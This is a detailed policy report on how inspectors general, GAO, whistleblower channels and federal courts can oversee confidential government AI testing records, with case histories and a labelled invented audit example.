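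The Justice Department's inspector general usually got the documents eventually, because the Attorney General or the deputy gave permission for particular reviews. But this meant he needed the consent of officials whose department he was investigating. FBI lawyers also read files before releasing them, which caused long delays. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about restrictions at the Justice Department and two other agencies. Congress then barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access.

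The department's Office of Legal Counsel ruled on the dispute in July 2015, concluding that the three restrictions applied to the inspector general. It found that their exceptions let him see the material for most reviews of criminal law enforcement, but not for reviews with little connection to it. The office reasoned that Congress had protected these records to preserve privacy and grand jury secrecy, and would have written an explicit exception if it wanted one. It also decided that the spending rule had not changed this.

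The opinion had a respectable legal basis, since courts often let a specific law prevail over a general one, but in practice it let a department's lawyers decide which records its auditor could see. Groups with different politics objected, including POGO, a watchdog group, in *All Means All*, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*. Heritage suggested granting access "notwithstanding any other law", or stating that no restriction applied to inspectors general unless the restriction expressly said so.

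Congress combined the two ideas in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. Under the Act, an agency can deny its inspector general access only if a statute expressly refers to the inspector general and limits that access. Grand jury material is an exception. If an inspector general outside the Justice Department requests it, the Attorney General has 15 days to decide and can refuse for reasons that include a serious threat to national security.

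Most of the arguments that Commerce lawyers might make for withholding AI files fail under the 2016 wording. The Trade Secrets Act does not mention inspectors general. Confidentiality promises in testing agreements and decisions to classify reports are not statutes, although auditors still need clearances to read classified results. The inspector general must keep the same secrets, because access to a document does not include a right to publish it.

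### Which inspector general covers which AI files?

CAISSI, which tests models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. The department also runs export controls, so its inspector general covers both CAISSI and the officials who suspended access to Anthropic's models in June. Other agencies with duties under Executive Order 14409 have their own inspectors general.

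| AI work | Inspector general | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's tests and Commerce export controls | Commerce | No right to records held only outside the department |
| The NSA's classified benchmark | NSA | Does not audit CAISSI |
| Programmes under the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Community | Does not cover the Commerce Department |
| The Treasury's and CISA's work on the voluntary framework | Treasury and Homeland Security | Each secretary can halt some inquiries on security grounds |
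| Work by the National Cyber Director and the White House science office | None | No inspector general has the job of auditing them |

Suppose CAISSI finds a model safe to release and the NSA's benchmark suggests otherwise. The Commerce inspector general can check whether CAISSI followed its procedures, and the NSA's inspector general can check whether the benchmark team followed its own. Neither has a clear right to audit the whole decision. They could cooperate, but the law requires one agency to help another's inspector general only "insofar as is practicable" and where no statute or regulation prevents it.

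Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general to examine one subject across agencies. The one for Afghanistan reconstruction could examine the whole government's effort to train Afghan forces, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's part. No special inspector general is operating now.

The June directive shows why the boundaries matter. The senators who wrote in August wanted to know why the Commerce Department acted, and an inspector general could read the department's record of its reasons. But Transformer reported that the decision came from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. If so, the department's file may contain the official reason without showing who persuaded whom.

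### When the testers report to the White House

The Congressional Research Service's list of 70 inspectors general includes none for the White House. This matters for auditing CAISSI, whose officials reportedly now answer to White House advisers, but how much it matters depends on the arrangement.

If the link is only informal, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes, the officials still work for the Commerce Department. Its inspector general can obtain the emails they send and receive there, including any that ask for a finding to be changed. If senior officials move to the White House, as CNA reported was planned, their test files might stay at Commerce, but what they write in their new jobs could be held only in an office that no inspector general covers.

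The Commerce inspector general could ask the White House for records but could not subpoena them. The president's closest advisers might not have to help, because they may not count as an agency. An investigator who found two versions of a test report at Commerce could prove that the text had changed and question the department's employees about it. If an adviser had asked for the change during a conversation at the White House, the investigator would find it much harder to establish the reason.

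(The Super Intelligence Force raises a similar problem. The intelligence community's inspector general covers programmes within Jay Clayton's authority as Director of National Intelligence, but the White House could argue that the task force belongs to the president and is not one of those programmes.)

### Reporting an "urgent concern"

An inspector general may never look for an altered report unless an insider mentions it. CAISI employees can complain to the Commerce inspector general, who must protect their identities. In 1998, Congress created another route so that intelligence employees could report problems to lawmakers without leaking classified information.

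The process begins when an employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal for reporting, but not a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the agency head. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely.

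On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding it to Congress within a week.

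The Office of Legal Counsel told him that he did not have to forward it. The statute then covered only intelligence activities within the director's authority, and the office concluded that a president's conversation with a foreign leader was not one of them. Atkinson disagreed. On 9 September he told the committees that a complaint existed, though he could not disclose its contents. Adam Schiff, the House committee's chairman, issued a subpoena. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it, although the statutory timetable allows 21.

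Maguire was in a difficult position, because the complaint described a presidential conversation that might be privileged. The office's reading of the statute was defensible, but it allowed lawyers who worked for the president to overrule an inspector general about a complaint against the president. The complaint might have remained secret if Atkinson had not told the committees that he had it.

In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson did not work during the notice period. Congress restricted that use of leave in 2022. It has also removed the requirement that an urgent concern involve an activity within the director's authority.

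An NSA employee who saw someone falsify the classified benchmark could try this route, but it would work only if the benchmark counts as an intelligence activity. CAISSI's civilian staff could not use it, because the Commerce Department is outside the intelligence community.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would protect a different group, the employees and contractors of AI companies. It would forbid companies to punish them for reporting security weaknesses or legal violations to the government, to Congress or within the company. Workers could take a complaint to the Labor Department, and to a federal court if the department did not decide in time. A company could not use a contract to make them give up these rights.

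The bill protects people who report on developers but not officials who report on an agency. It could still help those overseeing CAISI, because a company employee could tell a committee what the company had sent the testers and what it had left out. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

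The president can remove most inspectors general of large departments for any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 law, a "substantive rationale" for each removal.

Trump did neither when he dismissed inspectors general on 24 January 2025. He removed at least 17, including those of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The Congressional Research Service counts 18. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". Trump told reporters that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or were not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

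Eight dismissed inspectors general sued after their agencies cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. At a hearing in March 2025, Judge Ana Reyes was reluctant to let the president break the law without consequence, but she doubted that reinstating them would achieve much.

She ruled on 24 September that it was "obvious" Trump had violated the act, as FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general because they had not shown irreparable harm. Losing 30 days of work was not enough, and Trump could have dismissed them again after giving Congress proper notice and reasons.

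The notice period gives Congress time to object or to ask what the inspector general was investigating. The notice must also disclose any inquiry into the inspector general's own conduct. But if courts will not reinstate an inspector general, a president who wants to stop an investigation quickly loses little by skipping the notice. The eight inspectors general who sued may still win some back pay. Judge Reyes paused their lawsuit to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for further arguments.

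On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in that case that Congress could not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", meaning for misconduct or a similar reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a precedent from 1935. The decision does not directly settle the inspectors' case, because the Inspector General Act limits how a president may remove them but not the reasons.

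Their lawyers may be more encouraged by another decision from the same day. The Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling suggests that the Court will enforce some procedural limits on removal, though it decided the case narrowly and may treat the central bank as special.

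*Slaughter* is a larger obstacle to reformers who want Congress to let presidents dismiss inspectors general only for cause. Supporters could argue that inspectors general investigate and recommend but do not regulate anyone, so they don't need to be under the president's full control. Opponents say a president must be able to remove an inspector general who does the job badly. Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department inspector general, filed a brief supporting the government in the lawsuit.

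The change in removal law also affects whistleblowers. Federal employees whose agencies punish them for reporting a problem can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported that the D.C. Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the president could remove the board's members without cause. A CAISSI employee who accused the White House of altering a test report might have to appeal to people the president could fire.

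### Open offices, fewer reports

Inspectors general can also lose capacity without anyone being dismissed. In September 2025, White House budget officials withheld money from the council that supports their work, forcing the council to close for more than a month. Its website and several inspectors' sites went offline, along with some forms for reporting wrongdoing. The money arrived in November.

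The Congressional Research Service also notes persistent inspector general vacancies in 2025 and 2026. An acting inspector general has the same legal powers as a permanent one, but someone who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to upset the president who fills it. Some offices now have political appointees in management, a sharp break from past practice. One early analysis found that some offices published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 budget year. Staff cuts may explain part of the drop, so the drop does not prove that anyone suppressed a report.

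No inspector general appears to have published a review of CAISSI or Executive Order 14409, though the NSA's inspector general could have examined the benchmark in secret. The Commerce inspector general could open an inquiry independently or at the request of Congress. A committee chair who expects a long fight over CAISSI's test reports could ask the inspector general to collect the original and edited versions now, before anyone moves or deletes them.

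## What have audits found about how agencies protect confidential filings?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can follow a document from one department to another, which most inspectors general cannot do. The GAO and inspectors general have both examined how agencies protect sensitive records. Their findings, and the notices agencies send after a break-in, show how an AI filing system could fail.

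### GAO's right to see the files

Every agency must give GAO the information GAO requires about the agency's activities, under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 U.S.C. 716). GAO can study a programme on its own initiative, and must do so if either chamber of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction asks.

If an agency withholds a record, GAO can send the agency's head a formal request. The head has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. GAO can then report the dispute to the president and Congress, and it can sue after another 20 days. It cannot sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over records that the Freedom of Information Act would protect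 as internal deliberations or law enforcement files, by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

The Trade Secrets Act is a general ban that does not single out GAO, so it probably would not protect the Commerce Department from a lawsuit over CAISSI's files. A certificate might protect some of the files, such as an adviser's comments on a draft test report.

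GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff. But this duty does not authorize GAO to withhold information from Congress, so a developer should assume that a committee can see whatever GAO obtains.

In 1980 Congress gave GAO the right to sue, and GAO first used it in 2002. The dispute began when two senior House Democrats asked who had attended meetings of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. They understood that some meetings had included political donors. GAO gave up its request for minutes and notes, but Cheney's office still refused to name the attendees and said GAO had no authority to investigate.

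In *Walker v. Cheney*, Judge Bates dismissed the suit without deciding who was right. He held that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had suffered no injury of his own. Any injury was to Congress, and no chamber or committee had subpoenaed the information or authorised the lawsuit.

GAO (2003) called the ruling wrong but did not appeal, because pursuing the case would have taken several more years. It said Bates had overlooked requests from four Senate committee and subcommittee chairs. It also objected that private citizens now had more power than GAO to enforce a right to government information. Bates had not ruled on agencies' duty to provide records, so that duty remained the same, but the threat of a lawsuit became weaker. According to the Congressional Record, the Comptroller General said GAO would not sue again without the support of at least one full committee with jurisdiction.

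Congress tried to strengthen GAO's position in the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which directs courts to recognise the "continuing force and effect" of GAO's authority to obtain records, including by suing. This helps answer one of Bates's objections, that a law from 1980 did not show what Congress wanted in 2002. But the Constitution requires anyone who sues to have suffered a real injury, and a statute alone may not create one. A GAO suit over CAISSI's records would be stronger if a committee had already subpoenaed them, which Democratic chairs could do from January.

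GAO has less access in the intelligence agencies. According to testimony by the transparency advocate McClanahan, GAO's head told Congress that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" its work, even when that work was for the intelligence committees. In 2010 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) directs the agencies to cooperate and forbids blanket refusals. But under it they generally withhold information from reviews of "core" work such as collection, analysis and counterintelligence, and they may not hand over details of covert action or of sources and methods. They must give written reasons when they refuse.

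The NSA's classified AI benchmark could count as either core intelligence work or cybersecurity. If the agency had told the intelligence committees that it was cybersecurity, it could hardly tell GAO that it was core intelligence work.

GAO depends heavily on agencies' cooperation because lawsuits are slow and uncertain. In May 2026, its leaders told staff about "significant access issues" and named the Commerce Department among the least cooperative agencies, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). Some agencies refused to cooperate because a committee's ranking member, currently a Democrat, had requested the study. This objection is weak because GAO can start a study without any request, and it will mostly stop applying when Democrats become chairs. GAO's general counsel said GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work.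 The Education Department also regularly delayed its answers under President Biden.

GAO can sometimes audit an agency that refuses to cooperate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would not meet GAO's auditors or answer their questions despite at least five requests, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*. The auditors instead studied the bureau's staff cuts using court filings, official notices and press releases. An auditor of confidential AI filings would have almost no public records to rely on.

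The White House has been less forthcoming than many agencies. GAO asked it and 25 agencies about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting programme. Ten agencies supplied nothing, and the White House answered some questions but provided no documents or interviews, according to NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. The Information reported a plan to move CAISSI's leaders to the White House. If that happens, GAO may have similar trouble obtaining the records they create there.

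### Two intrusions and an insider

EDGAR, the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was receiving more than 1.7 million filings a year in 2017, according to MeriTalk. That August the commission learned that someone might have traded illegally on information from an intrusion it had detected in 2016. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, disclosed the intrusion on 20 September. Piwowar (2017), one of the commissioners who ran the agency, wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he had only recently learned of it. If an overseer had asked him about intrusions a few months earlier, he could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

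The first public account was also incomplete. Investigators later found that the intruders had opened a test filing containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*. An inventory of only live filings would have missed the test filing.

The SEC knew before the intrusion became public that its staff were careless with nonpublic information. In 2014 its inspector general could not find some laptops that may have held such information and found that employees had sent it by improper means, MeriTalk reported. After the intrusion became public, the auditors' findings depended on what they examined. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the SEC's Progress in Enhancing and Redesigning the EDGAR System* (2017), dated eight days after Clayton's disclosure, credited the agency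 with several improvements in how it planned and governed the redesign. A year later, the office's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* (2018) made 14 recommendations.

In January 2024 an intruder got into the tool that chemical plants used to file security information with CISA. According to CISA (2024), the intruder may have opened the plants' survey answers, security plans, vulnerability assessments and information submitted to vet personnel. Like the most dangerous AI filings, these files could help an attacker.

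CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data out of the system, but this is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have recorded a theft. According to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, the outlet's reporters revealed the attack in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. CISA's letter to the people and companies affected is dated 20 June, 146 days after the intrusion ended. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* called the notice the agency's first official disclosure. CISA advised plants to maintain their security measures and account holders to change any password they had used elsewhere.

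That advice would have been more useful in January. An agency can send a short warning first and the details later, because it needs time to establish what happened and the SEC's experience shows that early accounts can be incomplete. A developer whose filing describes an unrepaired software flaw would want the warning within hours.

In early 2025 the Treasury let two members of its DOGE team into the systems that make most federal payments. They had permission to see the sensitive records they viewed. For *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), GAO compared the access that officials had approved with the accounts those officials had created, and read the logs.

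One employee could view, copy and print data in three systems. Officials also mistakenly gave this employee the power to alter payment records in one of them for about a day, because the approved request was confusing and nobody checked the account against it. GAO found no sign that the employee changed anything. However, the employee did send unencrypted payment information to another agency without approval, and the bureau's software did not block it. Officials had also given the employee a laptop without making sure the employee had signed the security rules.

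The second employee had no account but could ask staff to open any payment system and show the data on screen. No log entry linked this viewing to the employee, so officials could not give GAO a full list of what the employee had seen. The same could happen whenever an evaluator from another agency reads a CAISI file on a colleague's screen.

GAO selected 14 safeguards and judged that the payments bureau had fully carried out five. One of the 14 did not apply because the team had made no changes to the systems. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no position on the others. In June, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) was less critical, though it also found weaknesses. The two audits do not necessarily conflict, since GAO had chosen safeguards that matter most for users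 with unusually broad access.

### How to audit an AI filing system

Suppose an auditor examines an agency that has collected AI filings for a year. The auditor can compare what officials approved with what the system shows, as GAO did at the Treasury. The agency and figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Weakness it looks for | Invented evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the records | Incomplete inventory | Developers have receipts for 212 filings; the agency's register lists 200 of them | 12 ÷ 212 = 5.7% missing |
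| Test who can open them | Excessive access | 30 accounts can open filings; managers approved 18 | 12 ÷ 30 = 40% unapproved |
| Sample the access log | Viewing without a reason | 16 of 200 sampled entries match no assigned task | 16 ÷ 200 = 8% unexplained |
| Trace copies sent elsewhere | Uncontrolled sharing | The agency sent out 25 filings, 5 of them without written approval | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% unapproved |
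| Check retention and deletion | Records kept too long | 40 filings have passed their deletion date; 10 still exist, some in backups | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% overdue |
| Time the breach notices | Late notice | The agency found a breach on 1 March and told developers on 30 April | 60 days |

The auditor needs the developers' receipts for the first step because the agency did not write them, and the agency's own register would omit any filings it forgot to record. The auditor should also search shared folders and test systems for stray copies.

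Only the log result is an estimate. The log has 4,000 entries, too many to check by hand, so the auditor picks 200 at random and looks for a task that explains each one. Sixteen have none, a rate of 8%, which suggests about 320 unexplained openings in the whole log. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 4.2% and 11.8%, or roughly 170 to 470 openings. Some of them will have been innocent, and the auditor would have to ask the employees concerned to find out which.

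Even if all 200 entries had an explanation, the true rate of unexplained openings could be as high as about 1.5%, or 60 openings. (A common rule of thumb divides three by the sample size.) One of those 60 could be a leak, so the auditor should also pick out suspicious entries, such as large downloads or visits by people about to resign. In 2017, the SEC's inspector general reviewed a nonstatistical sample of 6 of 29 changes to EDGAR. A sample like that can uncover problems, but it gives no reliable error rate for the other 23.

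GAO concluded that DOGE had not accessed the National Labor Relations Board's computer systems, but GAO examined only a limited period, the Daily Herald reported. GAO said it wanted to avoid overlapping with an inspector general's investigation.

An auditor can't find unrecorded viewings by sampling the log, but could look for them by comparing the log with visitor records and officials' calendars. If staff briefed a visitor on a filing and the log has no entry for that day, they may have used a copy outside the system.

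GAO is well placed to trace copies of federal filings because it can ask each agency that received one who opened it and whether they passed it on. The Commerce inspector general would need the other agencies' help to do this. If testing takes place on a developer's own servers, the company may have the best access log. GAO can subpoena a company's records only if a law or agreement already entitles GAO to see them, so CAISI's testing agreements would need to grant that access. The California State Auditor could take similar steps at Cal OES, and the European Court of Auditors could do so at the AI Office.

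Deleting old filings limits what an intruder can steal, but it can destroy evidence that someone changed a test report. An agency could keep the originals in a separate offline archive and stop all deletion when an overseer opens an inquiry.

GAO's Treasury audit ran from March 2025 to April 2026, and the employee with direct access had resigned before it began. An AI agency could check its list of accounts against its list of approvals every month, since this is a simple comparison. The outside auditor could then test whether the agency had done so.

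The finished audit is sensitive too, because an attacker could learn from it which defences are weak. The SEC's inspector general removed passages from the public version of its 2017 audit. An auditor of AI filings could publish the percentages and recommendations and give the technical details only to the agency and the committees that oversee it.

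## How do ordinary courts review decisions based on secret evidence?

A federal judge can cancel a decision that relied on a test report officials had altered, or order an agency to release a document, while an auditor who finds the alteration can only recommend a remedy. But few people can bring such a case, and the government may show the judge evidence that the other side never sees.

### Who can sue

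Every plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own, the rule that defeated GAO's suit against Cheney. A developer can do this if the government blocks its model. Members of the public who fear that officials ignored a warning about a model generally can't, because courts rarely treat a risk that everyone shares as one person's injury. Courts are therefore more likely to hear claims that an agency did too much than claims that it failed to read a filing.

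Under the Administrative Procedure Act, even an injured developer can generally challenge only "final" agency action in court. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talking to officials, and there may have been no order for it to challenge. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the AI testing framework, adds that companies left off the list of trusted partners cannot know why.

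Export controls are even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department's June directive violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but probably not that it was merely unreasonable.

Members of the public get into court mainly through records requests. Anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act and, if the agency refuses it, sue without showing any other injury.

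### What the judge reads

In an ordinary challenge, the court reviews the agency's record, meaning the material that officials had when they decided, and does not retest the model. The judge asks whether the officials obeyed the law, considered the relevant evidence and gave a reason that follows from it.

Agencies usually leave internal drafts and advice out of the record. If a White House adviser had softened a CAISSI report, the court might receive only the final version. Judges can look further when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after emails and testimony had shown how the Commerce Secretary really reached his decision.

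Courts handle secrets in several ways:

| Procedure | Does the judge see the secret? | Does the other side? | Can the court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Yes | Yes, or only its lawyers | Yes |
| Private filing (ex parte and in camera) | Yes | No, though it may get a summary | Yes |
| State-secrets privilege | Sometimes | No | No |
| Britain's closed material procedure | Yes | No, but a cleared lawyer acts for it | Yes |

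Protective orders work well for trade secrets. A company's lawyers can read a rival's test results on condition that they never show them to their client. Classified evidence is harder to share this way because the executive decides who gets a clearance. In a case about an Oregon charity that the Treasury had accused of supporting terrorism, a federal appeals court held that officials should have considered letting a lawyer with a clearance see the evidence or giving the charity an unclassified summary. The charity lost on that point anyway, because the court thought neither would have changed the result.

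The state-secrets privilege removes evidence from a case altogether. The leading decision, United States v. Reynolds (1953), arose when three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. The families asked the courts to reopen the case and lost. The privilege mostly helps a government that is being sued for damages. Officials defending a ban on an AI model need their evidence, so they would normally prefer to show it to the judge alone.

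Judges also defer, within limits, to officials' predictions about national security. In a 2025 records case summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), a judge criticised the intelligence director's office for offering "little more than boilerplate language" and wrote that "deference is not equivalent to acquiescence". An agency can often fix this problem with a better explanation. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* describes an April 2026 case about proposals to add foreign companies to the Commerce Department's export-restrictions list. The department won on a renewed motion, after further briefing, by identifying specific harms from disclosure.

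### Wind farms and TikTok

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had seen none of the evidence. The text of the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision.

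The D.C. Circuit ruled in Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government had to give the company notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to it before taking its property, but did not have to disclose anything classified. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and the president could have given the same order after considering Ralls's response. The two sides settled in 2015.

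A developer in Anthropic's position could use Ralls to demand the unclassified evidence of a "jailbreak", and might then show that it had already fixed the flaw. But the ruling also gives officials a reason to classify more evidence, because they don't have to share classified evidence with the developer.

A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. When TikTok challenged the law, the government gave the D.C. Circuit classified evidence that TikTok could not read, and TikTok objected. The court upheld the law in December 2024 on the public record alone, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Supreme Court's decision not to use the classified evidence, writing that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns".

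Courts could avoid the secret evidence more easily in the TikTok case than they would be able to in many AI cases. Congress had debated TikTok for years and the company's lawyers had negotiated with officials at length, so the public record was extensive. If the government blocks a model because of its score on the NSA's classified benchmark, a press release might be the only public record.

### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

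Two courts ruled in 2026 on whether the Defense Department could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then labeled the company a risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each label separately.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of the labels that designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms did not qualify, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported that she also concluded officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company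 for criticising the government.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The statute behind that label covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think honest restrictions were the kind of risk the law meant. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. One label therefore remains in force while a permanent injunction blocks the other, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

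The statute the D.C. Circuit applied has its own rules for secret evidence. The company receives the unclassified, unprivileged part of the record, and only the court receives the classified part. But the central fact was undisputed, since Anthropic says openly that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both rulings also depended largely on the wording of a statute. They are weak guides to how judges would treat a secret test score that a developer says is wrong.

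Judge Lin could find some evidence of officials' motives in their public attacks on Anthropic on social media. An official who used a confidential testing process to punish a company would leave less evidence of motive.

### Asking for the documents

Four of the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions matter most for AI filings. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, while Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and some communications with the president. An agency that withholds records must give the court a *Vaughn* index, which lists each record and the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the records in private.

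The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop in the country earned from food stamps. Since 1974 courts had generally asked whether releasing such data would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too.

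Most filings under CAISSI's testing agreements would probably qualify for FOIA's Exemption 4. An embarrassing account of an accident could qualify as easily as a valuable design, as long as it counts as commercial information. Requesters can still challenge the withholding, because a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm from the release. Courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4.

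Companies can also sue to keep an agency from publishing information. When Chrysler tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce, the Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. Chrysler could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it could ask a court to review the agency's decision to publish and to block a release the Act forbids. If CAISSI resumed publishing test results, a developer that objected to its score could sue in the same way.

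### The suit over the testing framework

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the White House's AI testing framework, and on 1 September it sued them. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the companies involved and the criteria for giving them access to models, but said it did not want classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also sought a preliminary injunction to speed up the agencies' search, since each new model could go through testing before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

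The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint status report on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny, a small website that summarises AI lawsuits, describes what the index lists:

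- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government offers on its legal authority. It cites Exemption 5.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that may use a model before its release. The government cites Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, because it says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

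Although the records stay secret, the index shows that the messages run from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework.

The claim that the framework is classified looks open to challenge. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that a court can accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is reasonably specific, fits the exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. Here there is contrary evidence. The complaint quotes an unnamed White House official who, when declining to describe the framework in August, began, "Just because things are unclassified". *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) also noted that the executive order did not classify the framework. The government could answer that the official was careless, or that someone properly classified the text later.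 The 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify a document after a request arrives if a senior official directs it.

The government's other grounds vary in strength. It bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A set of rules for companies does not clearly fit either category. Exemption 5 does not normally protect the final rules an agency applies, but it could well protect the draft order and the legal discussion in it. The administration made a similar claim in November over a legal memo about a jet that Qatar gave the president. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) quoted a White House official who called that "standard procedure".

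Judges can release some of the material and withhold the rest. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* reports that on 14 October a Washington judge accepted some of the tax agency's arguments and rejected others in a case over a request for the agency's descriptions of its AI models. The framework is short enough for a judge to read in half an hour and mark up line by line.

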